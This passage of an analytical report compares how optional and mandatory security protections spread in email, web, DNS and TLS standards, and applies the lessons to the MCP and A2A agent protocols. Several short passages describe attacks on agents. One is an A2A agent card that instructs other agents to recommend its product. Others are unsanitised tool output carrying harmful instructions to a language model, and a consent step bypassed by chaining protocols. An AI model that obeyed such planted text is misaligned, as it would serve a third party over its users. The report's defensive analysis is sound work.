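Much of this may not have been malicious. Cisco advertised security devices that replaced the command with Xs to inspect the mail. Cisco did not discuss the risks in its documentation, so administrators may not have known they were exposing their users' messages. Of the 423 networks where every mail server was affected, 43% belonged to corporations. A company's gateway could do similar damage to agent traffic if it removed an optional extension it didn't recognize.

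### MTA-STS

In IETF slides with the same title as the study, Durumeric concluded that STARTTLS gave no protection against active attackers, and pointed to a proposal for a stricter scheme. The IETF published the resulting standard, MTA-STS, in 2018. The blogger robalexdev also presents MTA-STS as a way to improve email security in a post about his audit of several large mail providers.

A domain that adopts MTA-STS publishes a policy on a website under its own name. The policy lists the domain's mail servers and sets how long senders should keep the policy. During that time, a sender that supports MTA-STS may deliver mail to the domain only over TLS, to a listed server with a valid certificate. An attacker who removes STARTTLS can then delay a message but not read it.

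The sender fetches the policy over HTTPS, so an attacker can't alter it in transit. As with Sheffer and Reddy's scheme for browsers, the weak point is the first contact, when an attacker can hide the DNS record that announces the policy.

MTA-STS is also optional at both ends, and it takes more work to run than STARTTLS. The receiving domain has to maintain a website, a policy and valid certificates, and gets no benefit from senders that don't look for the policy. A mistake can also stop mail from arriving, so MTA-STS has a testing mode in which senders report failures but deliver the mail anyway.

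### SSL stripping and HSTS

In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike demonstrated a similar attack on the web, called SSL stripping. People usually typed web addresses without "https", so the browser first requested an unencrypted page, and the site redirected it to the encrypted version. Marlinspike's tool intercepted this exchange, using HTTPS with the site and plain HTTP with the browser. It also changed secure links to insecure ones. The browser gave no warning because it never received a certificate to check.

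HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which the IETF standardised in 2012, prevents this on sites whose HSTS policy the browser has already stored. The site sends the policy in a header, which requires the browser to use HTTPS for a given time, often a year. During that time, the browser changes any insecure address for the site to a secure one before it connects, and doesn't let the user click past a certificate error. To protect first visits too, browser makers include a list of sites that have asked to be HTTPS-only from the start.

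HTTPS has become normal on the web. Helme's June 2026 counts of TLS versions add up to about 647,000 of the million most popular sites, and some of the rest may not have responded. HSTS can't explain much of the growth in HTTPS. Browsers ignore the HSTS header unless it arrives over HTTPS, so it only strengthens the protection of sites that have already switched.

Free certificates probably explain more. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free and software can renew them automatically, which removed two of the obstacles Dukhovni had described a year earlier. Hosting companies could then turn on HTTPS for all their customers.

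Browsers gave site owners reasons to adopt HTTPS. From July 2018, Chrome labelled every page without HTTPS "Not secure", which could scare visitors away. Browsers also supported the faster HTTP/2 protocol only over encrypted connections.

It's hard to tell how much each of these contributed, because they overlapped. Warnings would probably have achieved less without free certificates, since many small sites would have had to pay to remove the label. Free certificates might also have achieved less without warnings. In email, where hardly anyone checked certificates, 18% of domains had a trusted certificate that matched neither the domain nor its mail server. A lower price alone would not have given those operators a reason to fix the mismatch.

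### DNSSEC

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and mail servers use it to find where to deliver messages. DNSSEC lets a domain's owner sign its DNS records so that anyone who looks them up can detect a forgery. The IETF published the current version in 2005. Ten years later, fewer than 0.6% of .com and .net domains used it, according to studies that Durumeric and colleagues cite.

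The researchers found 14,600 public DNS servers that gave forged addresses for Gmail's mail servers, but the effect was small. Even in Slovakia, the worst-affected country, only 0.08% of messages to Gmail came through one of these addresses.

A domain's owner has to manage the signing keys, and a mistake can make the domain unreachable for everyone who checks the signatures. Signing helps only if other people check, and visitors to an unsigned domain see no warning. The Dutch and Swedish registries, which manage .nl and .se, offered discounts for signed domains and got much higher uptake, which suggests that cost was a large part of the problem.

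### MCP servers without authentication

Two sources give very different figures for MCP. Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)*, reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication. Hyrax, a company that sells code-security tools, refers in its article *MCP 2026-07-28 Goes Stateless* (2026) to "the 91.5% of servers" that weren't running the authorization layer.

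Hyrax's figure of 91.5% is the share of servers left after subtracting the 8.5% that used OAuth in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the company Astrix Security. Skverer's team had a language model read the descriptions of 5,205 open-source projects on GitHub. About 53% used fixed API keys or access tokens, and the model couldn't identify the type of credential for another 26%. In all, 88% needed some kind of credential, so most of the 91.5% also required a credential, though the model didn't identify it as OAuth.

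Skverer mainly studied the credentials an MCP server uses to reach other services, such as GitHub, so the results are weak evidence about whether a stranger could use the server itself. Many of the projects were also probably local tools, to which MCP's OAuth scheme doesn't apply.

On 30 November 2026, 4,664 (53%) of the 8,774 hosted servers in AllMCPs, a directory of MCP servers, returned a full list of their tools without a login. Some of these servers may still have required a login to run a tool, so the share that was completely open may be lower.

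Two academic-style studies measured live servers in other ways. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found candidates through two search engines that index internet-connected devices, then sent each one an MCP handshake. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including software registries and website certificate records.

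| Source | Date | Sample | No credential needed | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | October 2025 | 5,205 projects on GitHub | About 12% | 8.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% | 30.45% |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 464 live servers in the largest scan; 414 audited over four scans | 23% of the 464 | 8.2% of the 414 |
| Aleinikov | 30 November 2026 | 8,774 hosted servers in a directory | 53%, to list tools | 34% |

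Padilla's study is easy to misread in the same way as Skverer's. It found that 91.8% of the audited servers lacked OAuth, and its discussion calls them "unauthenticated", but many used fixed tokens or API keys. Only 106 of the 464 servers in the largest scan let anyone run a tool without a credential. A few of the others were also open in practice because their fixed tokens were predictable or empty.

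Between a quarter and a half of remote MCP servers therefore probably require no login. The figures can't show whether this share is rising or falling, because each study found its servers differently. Small samples can be especially misleading. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg reports that his team found 1,862 servers and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools without authentication. This may be partly because open servers are easier to find and identify.

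### What the open servers offer

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so leaving them open wasn't necessarily a mistake. But one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use, and it let anyone look up more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

In *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported finding 12,520 MCP services in late April 2026. It sorted many of them by the names of their tools. Of these, 411 were for financial trading, though most only provided data such as stock prices. Another 687 offered control over a computer, and about 90 had tools with names like "run_command".

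Censys did not run any of the tools, so it couldn't confirm that they worked or would have run without a login. Some of the services may have been fakes. One was labeled as a company's production server and listed what looked like API keys, but Censys thought it was probably a trap for attackers or a test.

Many servers were also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 were gone three days later. Experimental servers like these inflate the count of unprotected servers without putting much at risk, although a server that can run commands is dangerous even if it's only up for a day.

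Even servers with a login may not be secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. All 119 supported Dynamic Client Registration, which MCP's maintainers have since deprecated, and 96.6% had flaws related to it. Fewer than half of the OAuth servers in the study advertised this method, so the others may have fewer flaws.

It's also unclear how quickly servers adopt new revisions of MCP. In the Censys scan, 89.4% of servers reported the March 2025 revision, and fewer than 2% reported either of the two that had followed. However, Censys believed the March 2025 revision was the latest, so its scanner may well have requested that one. Under the old handshake, a server must agree to the requested revision if it supports it, even if it also supports newer ones.

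### Signed agent cards

There is much less evidence about A2A. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for agent cards on 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. They checked only each domain's standard public address, so they would have missed agents on internal networks or listed only in private registries.

A card counted as valid only if it had the eight required fields, and a signature isn't one of them. The total of 310 therefore doesn't show how many operators sign their cards. Downloading the cards and counting the signatures would be a simple way to test whether this option is spreading.

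Guirao Aguilera and colleagues labelled one card malicious. Its description included a message to other agents that its product "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. A signature would not have prevented this.

### Why some options spread

The optional protections that spread were easy to turn on, or became easy, and a few large companies often turned them on for everyone else. The ones that stayed rare took effort to turn on, and operators who didn't use them faced no visible consequences.

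| Option | Who had to act | Cost to the operator | Consequence of leaving it out | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARTTLS | Often only the mail provider or software maker | Low | The mail arrives anyway | 82% of popular domains with mail servers, 2015 |
| Mail certificate that matches the domain | Each operator | A certificate to buy and renew | None, since senders rarely checked | 0.6% of the same domains, 2015 |
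| HTTPS | Often only the hosting company | None for the certificate since 2015 | A browser warning | About 647,000 of the top million sites, 2026 |
| DNSSEC | Each domain owner | Key management and a risk of outages | None that visitors can see | Under 0.6% of .com and .net, 2015 |
| Any login on a remote MCP server | Each operator | Setup and maintenance | Strangers can use the server | About 59%, 2026 |

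Optional protections can spread without a penalty for not using them, as STARTTLS did. It helped that turning on STARTTLS could do little harm, because a server that failed to set up encryption just sent the mail in plain text. HTTPS, which also stops active attackers, needed free certificates and browser warnings to become normal.

Operators have adopted logins on MCP servers more readily than DNSSEC or matching mail certificates, probably because they benefit directly. A company with private records on its server has a reason to keep strangers out. Signatures on agent cards are more like DNSSEC, since the operator does the work and other people get most of the benefit. Unless signing becomes the default or omitting a signature carries a penalty, signatures will probably spread slowly.

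Spending caps may be even harder to get adopted, since shops have a reason not to support them. Turning user confirmation on by default would also help less, because some users will turn it off to save time.

Partial uptake also makes it harder for careful operators to refuse unprotected connections. Durumeric and colleagues pointed out that mail providers could not refuse unencrypted connections until nearly everyone supported STARTTLS. If Gmail had done so in 2015, it would have rejected 40% of its incoming mail. An agent that refused every MCP server without a login would face a similar problem today, although it would lose fewer useful services if most of the open servers are experiments.

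## Do mandates hold?

The IETF can't fine a developer who ignores a MUST or recall the product, so a requirement holds only if someone acts on it. Supporters of mandates can cite weak modes that have almost disappeared from the web, while opponents can cite a requirement that developers ignored for years until the IETF dropped it. Requirements have held best when widely used products refused to communicate with systems that violated them.

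### Strong security in every product

The IETF's rule that its protocols must contain strong security originated at a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995. The IESG asked participants whether standards should support export-grade encryption. Schiller reports an overwhelming consensus for the best security available, regardless of national policies. Engineers call this the Danvers Doctrine, and the IETF later extended it to mean that all its protocols should operate securely.

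The rule required developers to include the security features but let users switch them off. Closed networks and slow processing were two reasons for this choice. Another was that no central authority is responsible for the internet's security, so the IETF saw its role as making sure the features existed for anyone who needed them. It also had no means of making people use them.

Requiring a strong mode doesn't remove the weak ones, and a requirement that names an algorithm needs regular updating. TLS 1.0 shows both limits. The IETF published it in January 1999, less than four years after Danvers. It made one strong cipher suite mandatory to implement but kept the export suites as options, and FREAK later exploited them. The mandatory suite also became outdated. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) lists the requirement to implement it among the reasons to abandon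 the old versions.

### IPsec in IPv6

IPv6 is the version of the Internet Protocol designed to replace IPv4, which has too few addresses. Its designers also wanted to build in security, so they required every IPv6 device to support IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates packets. IPsec works below the level of individual applications, so it can protect email, web pages and all other traffic without separate work by each application's developers.

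In December 2011 the IETF reduced the IPsec requirement for IPv6 nodes to a SHOULD. Jankiewicz (2011), in *IPv6 Node Requirements*, explains that developers could by then protect their traffic in other ways, such as TLS and SSH, which IPsec was unlikely to displace. Some devices also had good reasons to leave IPsec out. A sensor may have too little computing power to run all of it, and a device that runs one simple application may need only the protection built into that application.

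The old requirement also allowed products on which IPsec was close to useless. Two devices need shared keys before they can use IPsec. The rule required devices to accept keys that an administrator had entered by hand, but only recommended software that agrees on keys automatically. Entering keys by hand is impractical for more than a few devices, and Jankiewicz advises against it.

Many developers didn't meet the requirement to implement IPsec, and for years companies sold IPv6 devices without it. This had little effect on them because the standard didn't require devices to use IPsec, so a device without it could still exchange packets with almost any other. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Chown, 2019) kept its predecessor's statement that devices SHOULD support IPsec, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement.

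IPsec has succeeded in virtual private networks, where one organisation usually controls both ends and can insist on it, but requiring it in every device was a mistake. A rule that every MCP server must include MCP's OAuth scheme, even a tool that searches files on the user's own computer, would probably fail too. Developers would have fewer good reasons to ignore a narrower rule for remote servers that hold private data.

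### The retirement of RC4

RC4, a cipher from 1987, was for years one of the most popular in TLS. Researchers had published weaknesses in it by 2001, but they seemed tolerable. The BEAST attack of 2011 affected block ciphers in TLS 1.0 and earlier, so experts encouraged server operators to use RC4 with those versions instead (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, *Coming of Age*, 2018).

Two years later, researchers showed how to exploit small biases in RC4's output to recover a secret that a browser sends repeatedly, such as a login cookie. The attack needed about 67 million sessions, or 14 billion encryptions of the same text. In *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites*, Popov (2015) judged the attack to be on the verge of becoming practical, and the IETF banned RC4 from every version of TLS in February 2015.

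The ban applies to both parties. Clients MUST NOT offer RC4, and servers MUST NOT choose it. If a client offers only RC4, the server MUST end the handshake. Either party can enforce the ban alone. For example, a client that never offers RC4 will never use it, whatever the server allows.

This mattered because many servers still accepted RC4. SBA Research's *RC4 in HTTPS* describes a scan of more than two million HTTPS servers at about the time of the ban, in which 61.7% accepted RC4 and 16% preferred it to stronger ciphers. Actual use was much lower, at 0.13% of Chrome's HTTPS connections later that year, according to VentureBeat's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla will drop RC4 support*.

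Even a tiny share of traffic can stop a company from removing a weak mode. In May 2014 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other companies, debated switching off the RC4 cipher. According to Cloudflare's *The Web is World-Wide, or who still needs RC4?* (2014), only about 0.000002% of requests used RC4, but those requests came from thousands of people. The company gave RC4 a lower priority and left it on.

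The main browser makers acted together on RC4. On 1 September 2015, Microsoft (2015) announced that it would disable the cipher by default in early 2016, and pointed to announcements by Google and Mozilla the same day. Coordination helps because users tend to blame the browser when a site stops working. If only one browser drops a cipher, users can switch to another browser, and the site's owner has less reason to fix the site.

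Microsoft had been advising customers to drop RC4 since 2013 and planned to disable it in April 2016, but postponed the change after feedback from customers (Microsoft, 2016). RC4 still went from common in February 2012 to almost absent by March 2018, according to Kotzias and colleagues, who analysed 319 billion TLS connections from universities and research networks, mainly in North America. The decline took several years after the 2013 attacks.

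Browsers could solve most of this problem by themselves because RC4 endangers only the connections that use it. They had no comparable fix for DROWN, in which the attacker connected directly to the server.

### TLS 1.0 and 1.1

TLS 1.2 replaced TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in August 2008, but in 2012 about 90% of the connections in the study by Kotzias and colleagues still used TLS 1.0. By 2018 about 90% used TLS 1.2. The researchers found that browsers adopted new algorithms quickly but were slow to drop old ones. They attributed the delay to compatibility with old products, unmaintained software, and the difficulty of keeping up with how to use TLS properly.

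TLS 1.0 and 1.1 had become rare before browsers removed them. In October 2018, Google announced in *Modernizing Transport Security* that Chrome would disable both versions in early 2020. At the time, they accounted for 0.5% of Chrome's HTTPS connections. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla made similar announcements. VentureBeat's *Microsoft Edge and IE will disable TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* gives a share of under 1% for Edge and under 0.36% for Safari. Companies that needed more time could re-enable the old versions in Chrome until January 2021.

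The removal did not go to plan:

1. Firefox 74 made TLS 1.2 its minimum on 10 March 2020. Mozilla's *It’s the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020) described a button that let users connect to an old site anyway.
2. Google delayed the Chrome release, which left Firefox as the only major browser to have disabled TLS 1.0. Some government sites with information about COVID-19 still needed the old versions.
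3. Mozilla turned them back on remotely on 19 March, as its developers recorded in Mozilla's *Remote pref override to re-enable TLS 1.0*.
4. Microsoft postponed the change in its new Edge browser until at least July, according to gHacks' *Microsoft postpones TLS 1.0 and 1.1 deprecation to second half of 2020*.
5. By 1 July, Firefox 78 blocked the old versions by default again, as Sophos' *Firefox 78 is out with a mysteriously empty list of security fixes* (2020) describes.

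Mozilla's reversal was reasonable, since it is hard to defend cutting people off from health information in a pandemic to protect them from an attack that few would ever face. The reversal also shows how much the agreement between the browser makers mattered, because Mozilla on its own held out for only nine days. Once the emergency had eased, the browser makers dropped the old versions after a delay of only a few months.

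The IETF's ban on TLS 1.0 and 1.1 came last. The IETF had said that products SHOULD NOT negotiate either version, and Moriarty and Farrell changed this to MUST NOT in March 2021, more than twelve years after TLS 1.2 came out. Böck (2021), in *IETF formally deprecates TLS 1.0 and 1.1*, wrote that the decision "merely codifies what is already widespread practice".

The ban still had some effect. Moriarty and Farrell wanted to give developers another argument for dropping the old versions, which is useful to an engineer whose manager worries about losing a customer. They also updated 84 other IETF documents, some of which still required TLS 1.0 as a minimum or described it as the most widely deployed version. The ban left TLS 1.2 as the only older version to fall back to. The marker in TLS 1.3 already covers that case, so they could retire the signal that the POODLE researchers had proposed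 for unnecessary retries.

### Encryption in HTTP/2

HTTP/2, which the IETF published in 2015, loads web pages faster than its predecessor. The working group discussed requiring encryption but could not agree, so the standard defines both encrypted and unencrypted forms.

The makers of Chrome and Firefox said they would support HTTP/2 only over TLS, and no major browser has supported the plain-text form. They did this partly for security and partly because network equipment built for the older HTTP often mishandled anything new in plain text but could not read or alter encrypted traffic.

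A site owner who wanted the faster protocol therefore had to get a certificate. The IETF followed the browsers in 2022, when its revision of HTTP/2 deprecated the method for upgrading a plain-text connection, which had never been widely deployed. HTTP/3, published the same year, always encrypts connections. Operators can still use plain-text HTTP/2 between machines in the same data centre, where no browser is involved.

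### Who enforced the rules

| Rule | In the standard | Who refused to connect | Cost of ignoring it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support IPsec in IPv6 | MUST until 2011, then SHOULD | Hardly anyone | Almost none | Many devices lacked it |
| Don't use RC4 | MUST NOT from 2015 | Browsers, from 2016 | Browsers can't open a site that supports nothing else | Almost gone by 2018 |
| Don't use TLS 1.0 or 1.1 | MUST NOT from 2021 | Browsers, from 2020 | Browsers block a site that supports nothing newer | Rare on popular sites |
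| Encrypt HTTP/2 | Never required | Browsers, from the start | The site keeps the slower protocol | Universal in browsers |

The wording of the standard explains little about which rules held, since the strictest rule for developers failed and a rule that the IETF never adopted succeeded. In APNIC's *Coming of age* (2018), Kotzias credits much of the improvement in TLS to a few large vendors, including Cloudflare, Facebook and Google, that became more active in standards bodies. Mostly the same companies could then put the standards into effect.

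The comparison isn't entirely fair to IPsec, because three of the rules were easier to follow. Most operators could obey the two bans by changing a setting or installing an update, and almost everyone already had something better to use. IPsec required developers to build and maintain a large feature. Developers also have to build user confirmation, so the quick disappearance of RC4 may be a poor guide to how a confirmation mandate would fare. The main advantage browsers had was that they could see which cipher a server had chosen, and a confirmation mandate would have no similar check.

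### Why TLS 1.3 had to look like TLS 1.2

Even when both ends support a requirement, equipment between them can make it fail. Companies and schools often run firewalls and filtering proxies that inspect the TLS handshake. These devices should ignore what they don't recognise or leave the connection alone, but many dropped any connection whose handshake didn't look like TLS 1.2.

When Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017, Chromebooks in a Maryland school district lost their connections because the district's proxy could not handle it. Google turned it off, and browser developers and large websites then spent much of the year testing variations of the protocol on real users to find one that passed through such equipment.

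They ended up disguising the new protocol. A TLS 1.3 handshake now resembles one in which a client resumes an earlier TLS 1.2 session:

- The client states its version as TLS 1.2 in the old field, and lists its real versions elsewhere.
- It sends an invented identifier for an earlier session, and the server repeats it.
- Both parties may send the obsolete message that used to switch encryption on. Many devices stop inspecting the handshake when they see it.
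- When a server asks the client to start again, its request has the same format as an ordinary reply.

The designers also had to renumber one extension, because the encryption software in some printers already used its number for something else.

None of this weakened the encryption or brought back the banned algorithms, but the work delayed the standard and the disguise made it more complicated. Neither end of the connection could enforce a rule against the devices responsible, because their owners had installed them on purpose.

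MCP could develop the same problem, because the headers that let gateways inspect its requests also make it easier for a badly written gateway to block anything new. If the maintainers later required a field for user approval, such gateways might reject requests that included it. Encryption can't solve this when a company has deliberately given its gateway access to the messages.

### Extension points that nobody uses

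The IAB, which oversees the internet's architecture, drew a general lesson from cases like this in RFC 9170 (2021). Protocols usually have extension points, where designers can add something later. If nobody uses one for years, it tends to stop working, because developers never test how their software responds to a new value. Some write code that assumes the value will always be the only one they have seen.

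One example is the part of the TLS handshake where a browser names the site it wants. Its designers allowed for several types of name but defined only one. So much software now expects that type that adding another has become impractical.

The best remedy is to use the extension points regularly. Products with nothing real to add can send meaningless values that the standard reserves for this purpose. Kotzias and colleagues mention that Chrome does this in TLS, with a technique called GREASE. A server that fails when it receives an unknown value then does so while its developer is still working on it, rather than years later when the value has a meaning. GREASE tests only whether the other party ignores unknown values, not whether a real feature would work.

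This matters for plans to add protections to agent protocols as extensions. An MCP client could include a made-up extension in some requests now to expose servers and gateways that can't handle unknown extensions. In A2A, tests should also check that agents reject clients that lack a required extension. If hardly any agents require an extension, developers may never discover that their agents fail to do this. A conformance test with a made-up required extension would reveal the failure.

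### Tolerating faulty products

Many internet engineers learned the maxim of Jon Postel, who edited the early standards, that software should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. In RFC 9413, published in 2023, the IAB argued that liberal acceptance does harm in the long run. If products accept a faulty message, the developer at fault may never notice. Other developers then have to accept it too, and eventually the fault becomes an unwritten part of the standard.

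Browsers' retries before POODLE followed this course, and every new browser had to work around the same faulty servers to avoid looking broken.

The IAB recommended that products treat many errors as fatal and report them clearly, and that standards bodies keep correcting a protocol after they publish it. A fatal error ends the connection, which gives developers an immediate reason to fix the mistake. But while faults are common, a strict product loses out to a lenient one, because users see only that the lenient one works. Strictness is therefore easiest to adopt in a protocol's first years, or when all the major products introduce it together.

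Some leniency is correct. A server can accept an old version when the standard permits it, and extensions depend on clients ignoring the ones they don't recognize. Leniency becomes a problem when a product ignores a breach of a MUST. For example, an MCP client that received no sign of PKCE support and continued anyway would help keep a faulty login system in use.

### How PKCE became a requirement

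PKCE, which protects the code that a client exchanges for an access token, took about ten years to go from an add-on to a general requirement.

The IETF published PKCE in 2015 for public clients, OAuth's term for apps that can't store a secret securely. A phone app is the usual example, since anyone who downloads it can extract a password stored inside. Another app on the same phone could sometimes intercept the login code and, without PKCE, exchange it for a token.

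In 2017 the IETF required PKCE for apps installed on phones and computers. In January 2025 it required PKCE for all public clients, recommended it for other clients, and required authorization servers to support it. The draft of OAuth 2.1 extends the requirement to nearly every client that uses an authorization code, except some that have an equivalent protection. The Model Context Protocol has required authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1 since March 2025, although the IETF had not finished the standard by then.

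PKCE was easy to adopt gradually. The client only needs to generate a random value and compute its digest, and has no keys or certificates to manage. OAuth servers ignore parameters they don't recognise, so clients could send the digest before every server supported it. The companies that did the work also benefited from it, because PKCE protected their own users' accounts.

While PKCE was optional, it had its own downgrade problem. If an attacker removes the digest from the opening request, a server that accepts logins with or without PKCE might mistake a PKCE login for one without it. The 2025 guidance requires servers to check that the beginning and end of a login are consistent, and to reject a client that presents the secret when the opening request contained no digest. A server that requires PKCE for every login rejects the opening request if the digest is missing.

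MCP's maintainers could skip most of this history because a new protocol has few old products to accommodate. They required PKCE of every client in the first revision that had an authorization scheme. By then the problem had long been well understood, but most remote MCP servers did not yet exist. That timing is a point in favour of waiting before imposing a mandate, but not for too long.

### MCP's issuer check

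The issuer check, which helps a client tell which authorization server sent a reply, is at an earlier stage. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that this check and the revision's other authorization changes are established OAuth practice, which the maintainers applied to clients that deal with many servers belonging to different organisations.

For now, authorization servers SHOULD send their identifier and clients MUST check it if they receive it. The client's duty is strict in its details:

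- It has to take the expected identifier from a description of the authorization server that it has already validated.
- The two identifiers must match exactly. The client can't overlook a difference in capital letters or a slash at the end.
- It has to check an identifier even if the server never advertised that it would send one.
- The check also covers error messages. If the identifier is wrong, the client must not act on the error or show it to the user.

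A server that sends the identifier MUST advertise this in its description, and clients then reject any reply from that server without it. As with MTA-STS for email, careful operators can therefore commit to sending it and get the full protection without waiting for other operators to do the same.

The maintainers expect to turn the server's SHOULD into a MUST in a future revision. They have given no date for it, but they encourage developers to send and check the identifier now. They have also said that until that revision sets out how to make the change, clients will keep accepting replies without an identifier from servers that don't advertise it.

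The new MUST will do little by itself. Many authorization servers are general login systems that companies bought long before they had heard of MCP, and their vendors may not follow its revisions. Complaints from customers whose MCP clients no longer work would get those vendors' attention. The decisive step is therefore for the client to refuse to proceed, as MCP already requires when PKCE support is missing. If the maintainers make the identifier mandatory but let clients continue without it, the rule will resemble the one for IPsec. If clients refuse too early, users will see failed logins and blame the client, as Mozilla feared they would blame Firefox.

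### AgentRFC

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) proposes 11 principles and a way of testing protocols and products against them. It came out in March 2026, before MCP's July revision.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Identity | Every agent has an identity that others can verify |
| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties a list of tools or skills to the agent that declares it |
| Delegation | An agent can't pass on more permissions than it has |
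| Prompt integrity | Outside text, such as a tool's output, can't change the system's instructions |
| Consent | Sensitive operations need the user's explicit agreement |
| Audit | Every operation leaves a record |
| Secure failure | Errors lead to the most restrictive behaviour |
| Credentials | Credentials end when the session does |
| Message format | Every message has a defined structure |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover suspension, resumption and recovery from errors |
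| Composition | Protections survive when protocols are combined |

Zheng and Zhang also sorted the properties they checked into four classes, according to whether the protocol requires them, recommends them, omits them, or lacks the whole layer to which they belong. This distinction is useful because a product that breaks a MUST has a fault, while a protocol may lack one of the 11 principles only because its designers disagree with Zheng and Zhang about what belongs in a standard.

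They first turned the rules in each specification, including 37 from eight MCP documents, into a formal model and had a computer search it for states that violate a principle. They then turned the violations into tests for real software.

The first phase covered MCP, A2A and three smaller protocols, and found 33 violations. The narrower second phase ran 42 tests on the official software kits of two protocols and on reference servers. The full results were to be published after the affected developers had had time to respond. The count of 33 is weak evidence about whether mandates hold, because it mixes broken requirements with principles that a protocol never adopted. The models were also small, with two or three agents each, and a person had to interpret the specifications.

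MCP requires servers to sanitise the output of their tools, which means removing harmful content from it before it reaches the language model. Zheng and Zhang found that MCP's reference software kit, the official code that developers build on, did no sanitising.

MCP's maintainers have a partial defence, since the requirement applies to servers and not to the kits used to build them. Kit developers can't know whether a tool will return stock prices or strangers' emails, so they might reasonably leave cleaning the output to whoever builds the server. But then every server developer has to notice the rule and write the code, and many will assume that an official kit covers the official requirements. As with IPsec, those who leave the feature out face no consequences, because clients accept their output anyway.

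The requirement's wording also makes compliance hard to check. Anyone can test whether a server offers RC4, but there is no comparable test for clean output, because harmful instructions to a language model can be ordinary sentences, and the same sentence may be harmless in a novel and dangerous in an email. A more modest rule, such as requiring servers to label text from outsiders so that applications can treat it with suspicion, would be easier to check, though the model may still follow instructions in labeled text.

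Zheng and Zhang's last principle points to a problem that would remain even if everyone followed a mandate. They modelled five combinations of protocols, connected by a program that passes messages between them, and found violations of 20 of the 21 properties they checked. In one violation, an operation that needed the user's consent under the first protocol could go through a second protocol that had no such rule. If MCP made user confirmation mandatory and A2A did not, an agent that used both might carry out the same action through A2A without asking the user or breaking either protocol's rules.

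## Who could make a protection binding in agent protocols

The people who write an agent protocol can change a SHOULD to a MUST, but they can't make anyone obey it. As of December 2026, nobody can both set requirements for MCP or A2A and enforce them. Each project controls its own specification, the IETF can offer standards for the projects to adopt, governments can pass laws, and the companies behind the large AI applications choose which servers their applications connect to.

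### Who decides what MCP and A2A require

Both protocols belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which grew from fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025 to more than 250 by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Its main backers include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation has a Governing Board, which Techzine says handles strategy, budget and membership policy, and a separate Technical Committee. The foundation lets each project decide what its specification contains.

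Anyone can propose a change to MCP, and the core maintainers vote on proposals every two weeks. The Model Context Protocol governance page lists six core maintainers and two lead maintainers, who also belong to the core group and can each veto any decision. One lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, helped create MCP at Anthropic. Seats belong to individuals, so maintainers who change jobs keep theirs. The Linux Foundation's company for such projects must approve changes to these governance rules, but not changes to the protocol. These eight people could therefore make authorization mandatory, unless a lead maintainer vetoed the change.

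As of March 2026, eight companies each held one seat on A2A's steering committee: Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Half the members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three votes are enough if only four members attend. Electronic votes require five members in favor. The committee was due to settle on a permanent way of choosing its members 18 months after the project began, which would be December 2026 if the project began when Google donated A2A.

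The same committee decides whether an A2A extension becomes official. The extension's supporters have to show that implementations exist and summarise community feedback and adoption. An official extension is still optional unless an agent's card requires it.

*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) argues that A2A's supporters include direct competitors, who will stay together only if none of them controls the protocol. That is a good reason to trust the protocol not to favour one company. But shared control may not lead to strict rules, since every company on the committee could have to change its own products to meet a new MUST requirement.

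### Withdrawing an unsafe option from MCP

In July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted a policy for removing features. According to the proposal behind the policy, large companies that use MCP had called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt" at a meeting in March. Developers had also complained that breaking changes could arrive without warning.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, a removal works like this:

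1. Someone proposes to deprecate the feature, and the core maintainers approve.
2. The next revision of MCP marks the feature as deprecated. The waiting period starts on the day that revision comes out, not on the day of the vote.
3. After at least twelve months, the feature becomes eligible for removal in the next revision.
4. The core maintainers decide whether to remove it. They may leave it in place for much longer.

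The maintainers can shorten the wait to ninety days if the feature poses an active security risk. A feature qualifies only if there is a published security advisory or documented attacks, and if the problem can't be fixed without removing the feature.

Even the fast route would probably take longer than ninety days because it needs two revisions, one to deprecate the feature and one to remove it. Past revisions of MCP came out three to eight months apart. At that pace, removing a feature would take between six months and well over a year from the discovery that it was dangerous, unless the maintainers published extra revisions. Browser developers responded to POODLE by changing their own products, and within seven weeks Chrome had stopped falling back to SSL 3.0 and Firefox had disabled it. MCP developers are also free to change their own products.

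The conditions for the fast route suit a software vulnerability better than a missing safeguard. SSL 2.0 would not obviously have met them before DROWN, when people knew it was broken but thought the danger was theoretical. Its removal would have had to wait the full twelve months, still far less than the twenty years it lasted.

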